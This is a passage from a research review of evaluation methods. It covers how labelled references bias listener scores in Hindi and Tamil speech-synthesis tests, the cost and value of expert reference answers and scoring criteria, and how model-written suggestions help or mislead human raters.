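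In the standard version, the instructions told listeners to play the labelled reference carefully "to understand high quality". The other version dropped the labelled reference but kept the human recording among the unlabelled clips. The standard version had 113 listeners in Hindi and 100 in Tamil, and the other had 102 and 97.

| Clip | Hindi, label | Hindi, no label | Tamil, label | Tamil, no label |
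|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 84.2 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 78.7 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 76.6 |
| VITS | 67.7 | 68.8 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| FastSpeech 2 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 66.8 |
| Anchor | 70.8 | 71.8 | 20.1 | 21.9 |
| Human lead over best system | 16.5 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 2.1 |

The human recording's lead shrank in both languages. In Hindi, it fell by 8.9 points, mostly because the human recording scored 7.8 points lower. In Tamil, it fell by 11.8 points because the human recording scored 6.5 points lower and StyleTTS 2 scored 5.3 points higher.

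The paper's margins of error, about 0.4 points, are too narrow because they treat all of a listener's 100 ratings as independent. A very cautious estimate counts each listener as a single observation. For the human recording, the standard error of the change is then √(15.5²/113 + 18.1²/102) ≈ 2.3 points in Hindi and about 2.4 in Tamil. The falls of 7.8 and 6.5 points are roughly three times their standard errors. The rise for StyleTTS 2 in Tamil is only about twice its standard error, and the 1.1-point rise for VITS in Hindi could easily be chance.

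Varadhan and colleagues also had fifteen listeners per language compare a synthetic clip with the human recording, without knowing which was which, and rate the difference from −3 to +3. In Tamil, StyleTTS 2 beat the human recording by 0.24 points, and listeners preferred it in 54% of comparisons, against 41% for the human recording. In Hindi, VITS and StyleTTS 2 trailed the human recording by only about 0.1 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the human recording's leads of 14 to 17 points when it was labelled. Removing the label didn't fully resolve the discrepancy, since the human recording still led by 7.6 points in Hindi.

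The three systems ranked in the same order with and without the label. The label would therefore not have changed which system a developer chose, but it would have changed the answer for a developer claiming to have matched human speech, a claim similar to those of human parity in translation.

The exclusion rule had a similar effect. As Varadhan and colleagues tightened its cut-off for the Hindi ratings, the human recording's average rose and the systems' averages fell, but the ranking stayed the same.

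### Scores built from a list of faults

A single score for naturalness leaves listeners to decide how much a mispronounced word matters compared with a robotic tone. The team therefore gave some listeners a scoresheet. They marked liveliness (L), voice quality (V) and rhythm (R) out of 100, then counted mild pronunciation mistakes (m), severe ones (s), skipped words (w) and other faults such as clicks and odd pauses (f). Apart from caps on the pronunciation penalties, the score was

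(L + V + R)/3 − 5m − 10s − 25w − 5f

A clip marked 85, 90 and 95, with one mild mistake and one odd pause, would score 90 − 5 − 5 = 80. Listeners could revise their marks if the score seemed wrong, but did so only 1.3% of the time.

Twenty people per language used the scoresheet with the labelled reference, and another 20 used it without.

| Language | Human recording, label → no label | Best system, label → no label | Human lead |
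|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 90.9 → 88.6 | 75.6 → 85.7 | 15.3 → 3.0 |
| Tamil | 94.6 → 96.0 | 88.8 → 91.1 | 5.8 → 4.9 |

Removing the label again cut the human lead substantially in Hindi, but this time mostly because the best system scored higher. All three Hindi systems and the anchor rose by 8 to 12 points. A more lenient second group of raters could produce the same pattern, because the human recording was already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. In Tamil, removing the label changed little. The scoresheet had already cut the human lead from 13.8 to 5.8 points with the label still in place.

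Only one pair of systems changed order in any of these versions. With the scoresheet and the label, FastSpeech 2 scored 0.4 points higher than VITS in Tamil.

The scoresheet reduced the standard deviation of the labelled scores by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil, but took nearly twice as long. Some of that reduction comes from the guidelines rather than better agreement. The guidelines suggest 70 for a robotic delivery and 60 for a rhythm that is much too fast or slow, so few clips could score below about 60 before penalties.

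In a smaller English test with 30 listeners, human speech led synthetic speech by 9.4 points in the standard version and by 1.1 points in a version with a scoresheet and no label. The team changed both features at once, so the test can't separate their effects.

### Matching, deference or different listeners

Varadhan and colleagues attribute the human lead mainly to "reference-matching bias", in which listeners reward a clip for sounding like the labelled recording. In a survey after the test, 55% of 89 listeners said one clip was better than another because it was closer to the reference. But that reason was one of the survey's answer options, so the figure may overstate how often listeners thought this way.

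The Hindi anchor is a better test of whether listeners rewarded likeness to the labelled recording. It was the human recording with its higher frequencies removed, so it kept the speaker's timing and intonation. It led VITS by 3.2 points with the label and 3.1 without, but should have lost ground to the systems without the label if listeners had been rewarding likeness. The Tamil results fit that explanation better, because StyleTTS 2 gained 5.3 points when the label was removed and the other two systems gained only 1.8 and 2.9. The label may have led listeners to underrate delivery that was good but different from the recording's.

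Listeners may also have deferred to the label, recognising the clip identical to the reference and giving it the high score the instructions led them to expect. This would explain why the human recording lost 6.5 to 7.8 points in the versions without a scoresheet, even if listeners didn't penalise the systems.

Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, found that naming a type of clip can shift its scores. They trained two groups of eight students to rate processed music and film sound with MUSHRA. Both groups heard the same filtered clips in training, but the instructor called them "anchors" for only one group. That group later scored the clips more than 10 points lower when they appeared beside other kinds of distortion than when they appeared among similar filtered clips. The other group scored them about the same in both settings. The students who had learned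 the term still identified the reference and graded the remaining clips as consistently as the other group did, so the name seems to have changed how they used the scale rather than what they could hear. The groups were small, and the label concerned the bottom of the scale rather than the reference at the top, but this is the closest available evidence on deference.

Differences between the listener groups could also explain part of the change in the Hindi and Tamil tests, since the paper does not report random assignment. But a generally stricter group would have lowered every score, and most of the systems' scores rose slightly.

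A rerun of the labelled Hindi test is harder to explain. The team added a stronger system, XTTS, and a second copy of VITS, and apparently used about 20 listeners. The human recording scored 76.4 and VITS 69.0, so its lead was as small as it had been without the label. With so few listeners, this could be chance, or the stronger system may have made the human recording seem less impressive. The human score also matches the one from the unlabelled test to two decimal places (76.39), so a copying error is possible. If the score is right, the label alone does not guarantee a large human lead.

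Deference is therefore the most likely explanation for the human recording's lower score, and matching may have added to the effect in Tamil. To separate the two, researchers could randomly label either the human recording or a synthetic clip as the reference. Deference would raise the score of whichever clip had the label, while matching would also raise the scores of other clips with a similar delivery.

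### Later tests of human and synthetic voices

Direct comparisons of the two methods are rare. In *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference*, Arijit (2024) asked a mailing list of hearing researchers whether anyone had tested the same systems both ways, and neither researcher who replied knew of a study. One had run a test without a labelled reference and found the ratings less consistent than in earlier MUSHRA experiments. In the Hindi and Tamil data, however, the standard deviations of the systems' scores changed by less than one point when the label was removed.

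ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) describes a similar test as an alternative when no reference is available or appropriate. Listeners judge the clips against their own expectations of good sound, and ITU recommends using experienced listeners.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test related questions but don't repeat the comparison. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) ran a MUSHRA test of expressive conversational English speech, and three systems scored higher than the human recording. They also played listeners one clip at a time and asked whether the voice was human or synthetic.

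| Voice | MUSHRA score | Share of clips judged human |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | 85.4 | 71.5% |
| ElevenLabs | 80.4 | 69.9% |
| XTTS | 76.6 | 41.8% |
| Human recording | 74.8 | 70.7% |

The team suggests that matching the reference inflated some systems' scores, but that can't explain why a system scored higher than the hidden copy, which matches the reference perfectly. Listeners may have liked a voice that they could tell was synthetic. The paper doesn't state whether this test labelled the reference, so its results can't show whether synthetic voices can outscore the copy even with a label.

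*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) measured human-likeness and preference separately. It compared six commercial systems with actors who had improvised customer-service calls. Listeners heard the caller, then the actor and a system giving the same reply, without knowing that either voice was human. Listeners who were asked which agent sounded more like a real person chose the system in 19% of trials. Those who were asked which agent they would prefer to talk to chose the system in 36% of trials overall, and in 49% for the most preferred system.

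The human voices therefore still scored much higher on human-likeness without any label. The actors had an advantage because they took part in the conversation, while the systems had only a transcript. Even so, the results suggest that the wording of the question can matter as much as the label. Raters in the Hindi and Tamil tests were asked to judge both naturalness, defined as similarity to human speech, and overall quality. A human recording should score higher on naturalness, but not necessarily on overall quality.

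Some evidence also supports keeping a reference. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) tests a version of MUSHRA in which listeners score one system at a time. It reports that ordinary category ratings bunched together for high-quality systems, while both forms of MUSHRA still separated them. It recommends references and anchors that closely bracket the expected range of quality. For a strong text-to-speech system, that could mean hiring a better speaker instead of using a flat recording from an old dataset.

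### What carries over to text

*Ready to Speak* (2026) applies MUSHRA to the content of AI answers. One synthetic voice read four answers to each question, so only the words differed. The labelled reference was a "gold" answer, and the instructions told listeners to score its hidden copy near 100. The researchers excluded people who scored the copy below 80 on more than 20% of trials. An answer better than the gold one could therefore at most tie with it, and listeners who regularly marked the gold answer down for its weaknesses risked exclusion. This rule is reasonable only when the reference is the single right answer, which is not the case for questions with many good answers.

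Labels can change ratings of news, as they did in some of the story experiments. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers rated human-written headlines as less accurate when the headlines were falsely labeled as AI-generated. Calling a text a "gold answer" could raise its ratings, though that study did not test this.

Raters need the reference to be labeled when it supplies knowledge they lack. A rater who doesn't know how to account for a lease, for example, needs to know which of several answers an expert has checked. The Hindi and Tamil listeners lost no essential information without the label, because native speakers already know how their language should sound.

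The hidden copy is also less useful in text. Readers can easily spot a word-for-word duplicate of a labelled reference, so its score shows little more than whether they were paying attention. An anchor is a better check. ITU also drops listeners who score the milder of its two standard anchors above 90 on more than 15% of items, unless so many listeners do this that the anchor itself may be at fault. A text project could plant a clear factual error in an otherwise good answer and drop raters who repeatedly approve such answers. The project must be right about the error, but it doesn't have to assume that the reference is the best possible answer.

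## Open-ended expert questions: what references cost and what they buy

A tenant who asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord could receive several good answers. One might explain how to write a formal demand, and another might recommend a free dispute service. As with stories, a rater can't mark one answer wrong just because it differs from another. But either answer may contain a false statement about the law that a layperson would probably miss. Raters therefore need expert knowledge. A reference answer can supply it, but can cost more than all the ratings it supports.

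### Which tasks gain from a human-written answer

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a human-written response helps with different types of task. They took 438 instructions of 11 types, from brainstorming to reading figures in a table, each with a human-written response. Sixteen screened annotators compared 1,752 pairs of model responses to these instructions, with four verdicts per pair. Judge models then compared the same pairs with and without the human-written response.

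The annotators never saw that response, so if the judges agreed with them more often after seeing it, this could not be because both had read the same text. That possibility was the main weakness in the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues.

The table shows how many percentage points the judges' agreement with people rose or fell when the judges saw the human-written response. The last column shows how often one annotator agreed with the most common verdict of the other three.

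| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | +8.2 | +4.2 | +8.3 | 71.9% |
| Classification | +2.1 | +5.6 | +5.4 | 69.8% |
| Reasoning over numbers | +7.0 | +0.7 | +3.3 | 74.3% |
| Extracting information | +5.9 | +3.1 | +1.5 | 73.8% |
| Summarising | −1.1 | +2.5 | +5.7 | 63.4% |
| Combining several documents | +2.5 | −2.0 | +4.8 | 62.8% |
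| Writing new text | +6.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 66.3% |
| Rewriting | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | 69.9% |
| Questions without a text | −3.2 | +1.7 | +4.2 | 59.5% |
| Fact checking | −5.0 | +2.8 | +3.5 | 71.0% |
| Brainstorming | −2.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 62.6% |
| All tasks | +1.7 | +1.6 | +3.2 | 67.0% |

The four tasks with the largest average gains are the ones Lyu and colleagues describe as having easily verifiable answers. Brainstorming, which includes requests for advice such as what to look for when buying a car, gained nothing. Each task had only about 160 pairs on average, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the overall pattern fits the earlier cases.

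A reference can also contain useful information that the judge fails to use. On fact-checking tasks, Llama did worse as a judge with the human-written response. Yet a simple program that picked whichever output was more similar to that response agreed with people 71.5% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

How the judge is told to use the reference matters too. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 judge models references written by GPT-4o. The judges averaged 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy with two existing prompts that offered little guidance, and 79.1% with a more detailed prompt. With the team's own prompt and no reference, they averaged 73.7%. The detailed prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference and to discourage content that went beyond it. On the tenant's question, the second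 instruction could lead a judge to mark down an answer for mentioning a dispute service that the reference left out.

Agreement with ordinary annotators is also an imperfect measure of a judge's accuracy on expert questions. The annotators in *HREF* had degrees but were not specialists in every subject. If a reference helped a judge notice a legal error that the annotators had missed, the judge would become more accurate but agree with them less.

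### Raters with a model answer still disagreed

Human raters saw reference answers in a Korean study by Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*. The researchers wrote 90 questions about Korean culture and society, some of which asked for creative writing or solutions to social problems, and collected answers from 31 language models. Fifteen native speakers, including five co-authors, scored the answers from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a scoring rubric and a reference answer that represented a 5. Two people scored each answer and had to justify their scores.

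The raters gave the same score 52.2% of the time. Their scores differed by one point in 30.7% of cases and by two or more in 17.1%. Two people choosing uniformly at random among the five scores would match 20% of the time, so the raters agreed more often than chance, but they still often disagreed even with the reference and rubric.

Agreement was highest on the worst answers and fell steadily towards the top of the scale. A reference for the top score may help raters recognise a clearly worse answer, but it shows only one way to earn a 5. The rubrics may not have helped much with other good answers, because questions with the same combination of subject and reasoning skill shared a rubric.

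Carelessness explains some of the disagreement. Son and colleagues found that some raters gave several answers the same score after very little time, while others spent more than 1,000 seconds on one answer. The researchers averaged scores that were a point apart and dropped answers whose scores differed by more, so the published scores look more consistent than the original ratings.

The study had no group without the reference, so it cannot show whether 52.2% was an improvement. GPT-4 also drafted each reference, and two authors corrected the drafts.

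More expertise and more time do not remove disagreement either. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. They often considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness. A reference could settle a dispute about a calculation, but probably not one about a slide's layout.

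### What experts charge

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of open-ended questions about Chinese law, some from real users and some in the style of judicial examinations. For each question, legal experts wrote a reference answer and then a list of scoring criteria. Three experts worked on each question in turn, and each earned between $44.10 and $73.50 per question.

The 872 questions cost about $154,000 in total, or $177 each. The final set has 649, partly because the researchers removed questions whose criteria could not separate stronger models from weaker ones. That raises the cost to about $237 per question kept. These figures cover both the references and the criteria, so the cost of the references alone is unknown.

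Ratings cost much less. The Korean study paid its hired raters $10 an hour, and they took about 150 seconds per answer, so each rating cost about $0.42. The annotators in *HREF* earned $16 an hour and took about 180 seconds per comparison, so each comparison cost about $0.80. One legal question with its reference and criteria therefore cost as much as about 220 of those comparisons.

Professional work can take longer still. The tasks in *GDPval* come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. The people who supplied them averaged 14 years' experience, and each task went through about five reviews. Grading took even more time than writing. Seven models each completed the 220 tasks in a public set three times, and three graders compared each result with the professional's work. That makes 63 comparisons per task, or 63 hours of grading if each took an hour.

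Graders saw the professional's work without a label and judged whether the model's version was better. They used it as a competing answer, like the human stories, and not as a guide to which facts were right, which is how graders used the legal and Korean references.

### When a reference repays its price

A reference can save money by making each rating faster. If it costs C to write and saves s per rating, it repays itself after

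n = C/s

ratings. Suppose a reference costs $120 and saves $2 of a rater's time. It breaks even after 60 ratings. If a project has two answers to a question and three people rate each, it collects only six ratings and saves $12. The other $108 has to be worth paying for greater accuracy.

The saving can never exceed the cost of rating without the reference. In the Korean study, each reference supported up to 62 ratings (31 answers, two raters each). Even if the raters would have taken twice as long without it, each reference would have saved only about $26. Savings are larger when raters are specialists. If a specialist earns $60 an hour and a reference saves ten minutes per rating, a reference that took seven hours to write at the same hourly pay would pay for itself after 42 ratings.

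A project can put a value on accuracy by considering what else the money would buy. Suppose a reference costs $120, and each rating costs $4 with it and $6 without it. The reference and six ratings then cost $144. For $132, the project could skip the reference and have 11 people rate each of two answers.

If each rater without a reference is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 11 is right about 92% of the time. Three raters with a reference would each need to be right about 83% of the time to match that. So the reference is worth buying only if it raises each rater's accuracy above 83%.

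Raters often make the same mistakes on expert questions, because most laypeople will believe the same plausible but false legal claim. Adding raters mainly corrects slips and differences in leniency, whereas a reference can supply a fact that none of them knew. Money is therefore best spent on references when raters lack the same knowledge, and on more raters when they read carelessly or apply different standards.

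None of these projects had people grade the same open-ended answers with and without an expert reference, so the time saved and the accuracy gained are both still guesses.

### Test sets and training prompts

A fixed test set spreads the cost of its references over every model tested, so each additional model lowers the cost per graded answer. If 20 models answer a question and three people rate each answer, the question receives the 60 ratings that the $120 reference needs. Chen and colleagues tested 18 models, so their cost of $237 per question comes to about $13 per graded answer.

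Other teams can also reuse the references. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, used a judge model to compare new outputs with the professional work from *GDPval*, so it needed no new expert answers or expert graders. The judging was less reliable than the references, though, as three small judge models agreed with one another on only 72% to 77% of comparisons in a check.

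References can be reused only if they stay out of training data, because a model trained on a reference can repeat it. Lyu and colleagues kept their main set of 4,258 instructions private and published a smaller set for developers.

For training, developers want many varied prompts and collect only a few ratings on each, so each reference gets little use. Shi and colleagues used 60,000 prompts with five candidate answers to each. Models compared every pair of answers, making ten judgments per prompt and 600,000 in total. At $0.80 per comparison, human raters would have cost about $480,000. Human-written references at $120 each would have added $7.2 million, and each would have been used in only ten comparisons. Shi and colleagues instead had a language model write the references, for about $40 in all.

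A reference for a training prompt can also be useful because the model can learn to imitate it. Shi and colleagues first trained a small Llama model directly on the references, which raised its score on AlpacaEval, a comparison with GPT-4's answers, from 25.0 to 53.9. They then trained it further on its own judgments of its answers. Its score reached 67.5 when it judged without references and 73.1 with them. Most of the benefit of the references in this experiment therefore came from imitation. An expert's answer could also serve for both imitation and grading, but a project that pays for one should count the two benefits separately, because only the second comes from grading.

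### Lists of criteria

An expert can also list what a good answer needs instead of writing the answer. Raters then check one requirement at a time, as they do with content units in summaries, but the requirements should apply to any good answer.

In the legal test by Chen and colleagues, each criterion covers a single requirement and allows only a yes or a no. It carries between −10 and 10 points, and negative points penalise errors or dangerous advice. An answer's score is the total of the points it triggers divided by the total of all the positive points available:

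R = Σ pⱼ·mⱼ / Σ max(pⱼ, 0)

Here pⱼ is the value of criterion j, and mⱼ is 1 if the answer triggers it and 0 if it doesn't.

For the tenant's question, a hypothetical list might give 8 points for the landlord's deadline, 5 for advising a written demand, 4 for a realistic way to enforce the claim and 3 for asking where the tenant lives. It might deduct 10 for citing a law that doesn't exist. An answer that meets the first three requirements but cites a nonexistent law scores (8 + 5 + 4 − 10)/20, or 35%. Without that citation, it would score 85%.

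The criterion about enforcement would accept either a court claim or the dispute service. If the expert had written "recommends the small claims court", the list would have the same bias as a single reference answer. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research assistants on everyday and professional tasks, experts tried to avoid this bias. For open-ended requests such as recommendations, their criteria check whether an answer meets the user's constraints, and a criterion tied to a particular example is optional unless the user asked for that example. The experts also included units, dates and tolerances in the criteria so that graders wouldn't have to search the web.

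*PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, argues that self-contained, objective criteria make grading style-neutral. That is probably true of tone, but a list of criteria can still favour long answers, because an answer that mentions more points has more chances to match. Negative criteria counter this only if the expert foresees the errors. An answer also gets no credit for a useful point that the list's author didn't think of.

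Writing criteria takes a lot of labour. HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, has 5,000 conversations about health. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such tests, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. At an assumed three minutes per criterion, the writing alone would have taken more than 2,400 hours. The survey calls the cost of having experts write criteria prohibitive and gives it as the reason for research on automatic methods.

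Experts can save labour by writing a single list for a whole type of task. For *ExpertLongBench* (2025), the list for one type of legal task took experts over ten hours, but graders could apply it to every document of that type. A shared list cannot include the facts of a particular case, so the project also supplied a human-written reference for each case.

Language models can draft grading criteria, but experts still have to revise them. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, started from model-written scoring rules that still took about 150 hours to revise over two rounds. For *Xpertbench* (2026), models drafted criteria from experts' reference answers, then experts rewrote the criteria, and most tasks ended up with 15 to 40 checkpoints. Criteria drafted from a reference may carry over whatever its writer chose to include. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this by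 having several experts write lists independently and then merging the lists.

A full reference answer can also expose mistakes in the criteria. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts wrote a reference answer for each task and graded it against their own criteria. If a good answer fails a criterion, either the answer or the criterion needs correcting. Chen and colleagues used models for a similar check, and reviewed any question on which a small model outscored a larger one from the same family. This can catch vague criteria, but it assumes the larger model gave the better answer, so researchers could also change a sound criterion that the larger model had failed.

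### References for a sample of prompts

A project that can't afford a reference for every prompt could commission references for some prompts. The table compares the cost of writing references for 1,000 prompts, using the invented price of $120 for a reference and the $177 that Chen and colleagues paid for a reference with criteria.

| Plan | Writing cost | What raters or researchers gain |
|---|---|---|
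| Reference for every prompt | $120,000 | Facts and one complete example for each rating |
| Reference and criteria for every prompt | $177,000 | The same, with separate checks for each requirement |
| References for a random 100 prompts | $12,000 | An estimate of how often raters are wrong |

The estimate in the last row is rough because it is based on 100 prompts. If raters judge 80 of them correctly, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. That is still precise enough to detect a problem as large as raters approving half of all wrong answers.

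The sample can also correct an average. Suppose raters without references approve 75% of a model's answers overall, and on the sampled prompts, specialists with references approve 12 percentage points fewer than the ordinary raters did. The project can then estimate the model's true approval rate at about 63%. It still won't know which of the other answers were wrong, so the correction is more useful for comparing models than for building a training set, where each label affects what the model learns.

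Another option is to collect ratings first and commission references only where raters disagree. If 17% of answers produced gaps of two points or more, as in the Korean study, and each of those answers came from a different prompt, the references would cost about $20,400 per 1,000 prompts rated. But this would miss the errors that every rater makes, which references are best at correcting, so the expert should also write references for some randomly chosen prompts.

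A test set may also need fewer prompts than its designers expect. Lyu and colleagues scored the same models on their private set of 4,258 instructions and their public set of 430, and the scores correlated at 0.99. At $120 each, references for the smaller set would cost about $52,000 and those for the larger one about $511,000. However, the models varied enormously in quality, which makes a high correlation easy to get. In a further test, the larger set distinguished 90% of the model pairs, compared with 80% for the smaller one. The larger set also covered three scientific tasks that the smaller one lacked.

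### Keeping references current

A reference can go out of date when the world changes, as in the question about the Summer Olympics. If a new law shortens the landlord's deadline from 30 days to 14, an expert may need to change only one line in a list of criteria. If the reference is a full answer, the expert also has to check whether other advice in it depended on the old deadline.

A reference can also go out of date because models improve, even if every fact in it remains true. The professionals' work in *GDPval* lost its lead within months. When Patwardhan and colleagues published *GDPval* in October 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with that work. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the best model at about 74%, and in April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9%. Graders and settings may have differed between these results, but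 a change in grading is unlikely to explain a 37-point rise.

Comparisons with a weaker reference also reveal less about the models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in quality between a model and the reference is ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the model's win rate, and the standard error of that estimate from n comparisons is

1/√[n·p(1 − p)]

If ties count as wins, p(1 − p) is about 0.25 at a win rate of 47.6% and 0.13 at 84.9%. A project would therefore need nearly twice as many comparisons at 84.9% to measure the gap equally precisely, and more than five times as many at 95%. Each comparison takes a professional over an hour, so the extra grading needed with an old reference can cost more than writing a new one.

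Patwardhan and colleagues expected this and suggested replacing the professionals' work with the output of stronger models. By July 2026, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a version of the test that rates models on the Elo scale, a system borrowed from chess, and gave no win rate against professionals. Elo ratings can still separate models that have all passed the human standard, but they don't show how good the work is in absolute terms.

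An expert's answer may still be a useful source of information even when model outputs are preferred to it. In *HREF*, all the judge models strongly preferred model responses to human-written ones in direct comparisons. Yet most of the judges agreed with people more often when they were given the same human-written responses as background. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the judges preferred the models' style, which need not make the content of the human responses less reliable. A project could therefore stop asking raters whether an output beats the expert's answer and still let them use that answer to check facts.

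The break-even calculation should include these recurring costs. If a reference costs C, lasts T years and needs m dollars of expert review each year, it must support

(C/T + m)/s

ratings a year to repay itself in time saved. A $120 reference that lasts two years and needs $20 of review a year costs $80 annually, so at $2 saved per rating it needs 40 ratings a year. If faster progress in AI cuts its useful life to one year, it needs 70.

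## References and suggestions written by a model

A language model can write a reference answer for less than a cent, while an expert may charge over $100. Judge models gain little from references they write themselves, but a human rater might gain more, because the model may know facts that the rater doesn't. However, the rater may also accept the model's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people checked a model's answer or used its help to judge a claim, a slightly different task from grading one model's output against a reference written by another.

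### Correcting a model's entries

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the US to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed an emissions table and a suggested entry attributed to an AI, such as 533 tonnes for a given category in 2020. Participants marked the entry correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions by hand to imitate errors that language models make on this task.

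Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers randomly varied whether participants had to correct entries they rejected, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Participants who had to supply corrections were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more wrong entries but also challenged fewer right ones. Accuracy did not differ between the groups in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra work seems mainly to have made participants more willing to accept suggestions.

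People who had just seen three wrong suggestions were not clearly better at catching later ones, and the bonus did not help either. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those who were sceptical of it missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct entries. However, attitudes were not randomly assigned, and suspicion helps in a batch where four of seven suggestions are wrong but could lower accuracy with a model that is right 95% of the time.

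The detection rate also depended on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Many mistakes in a model-written reference on law or accounting would be of this last type.

The experiment asked participants to correct suggestions, not to grade other outputs against a reference. Participants had the source table in front of them and knew that the suggestion might be wrong, whereas a rater with a reference often has no source and has been told to treat the reference as correct. A wrong reference can also do more damage than a wrong suggestion, since it can distort the grade of every output compared with it, while a missed error in a suggestion affects one entry.

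A rater with a reference sees two answers and may look more closely when they disagree, whereas the people checking emissions had no second answer to compare with the suggestion. Every group in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results cannot show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate.

### Explanations that help until they are wrong

For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues recruited 80 crowd workers, 16 for each of five conditions, and had each worker judge 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. Workers who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% for workers who also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and 74% for those who instead saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages.

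Workers took about 1.0 minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanation, compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. But only 78% of the explanations gave the right verdict. The table divides the claims by whether the explanation was right, even for workers who did not see it.

| What workers saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
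| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Checking a claim took 2.7 minutes when people saw the passages as well as the explanation, and adding the passages did not reliably stop wrong explanations from misleading them. Showing arguments for both sides made people rely less on wrong explanations but also removed much of the benefit of right ones.

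The groups were small. Based on the spread between workers, the fall from 49% to 35% is only about 1.7 standard errors, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that a wrong explanation is worse than no help. The 19-point gap between passages and explanations is better supported, at about 2.2 standard errors.

If the rates in the table held for other models, explanations would give higher average accuracy than passages whenever more than about 70% of the explanations were right. Current models would easily exceed 70% on claims like these, so a developer who cared only about average accuracy and speed would choose explanations. But the raters' remaining errors would be concentrated where the model is wrong, and training on their ratings would reward those mistakes.

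### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which parts of a model's help cause the trouble. Raters judged whether single sentences from the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual raters without it were right 75.1% of the time.

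The fact-checker did worse than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers therefore proposed leaving those sentences to human raters, and tested whether the fact-checker's output could still help them. One group of raters worked without the output, and nine other groups saw different parts of it. Each group had about 72 people.

Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, without the reasoning or verdict, reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. No other form of help significantly improved accuracy. When the fact-checker's verdict would have been right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it would have been wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right,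 but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

The finding that a verdict with reasoning misleads raters is better supported than the finding that evidence alone helps them. The evidence result has a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, so it could plausibly have arisen by chance. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the evidence gave no significant benefit, and showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy.

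Practice may also account for some of the gain in the study's headline result. When the fact-checker rated the sentences it was confident about and people with evidence rated the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. But the helped ratings came later, from a pool that included people who had already taken part. In the final round, unaided raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

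### Model-written answers on the rater's screen

An experiment by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, comes closer to a model-written reference. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including factual questions, reasoning problems and checks for unsafe behaviour by AI agents. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers randomised the order of the candidates and hid the model's confidence.

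The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of questions without help and 61.7% with the candidates. Human accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right by itself, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. The researchers caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the differences, but the pattern matches the earlier experiments.

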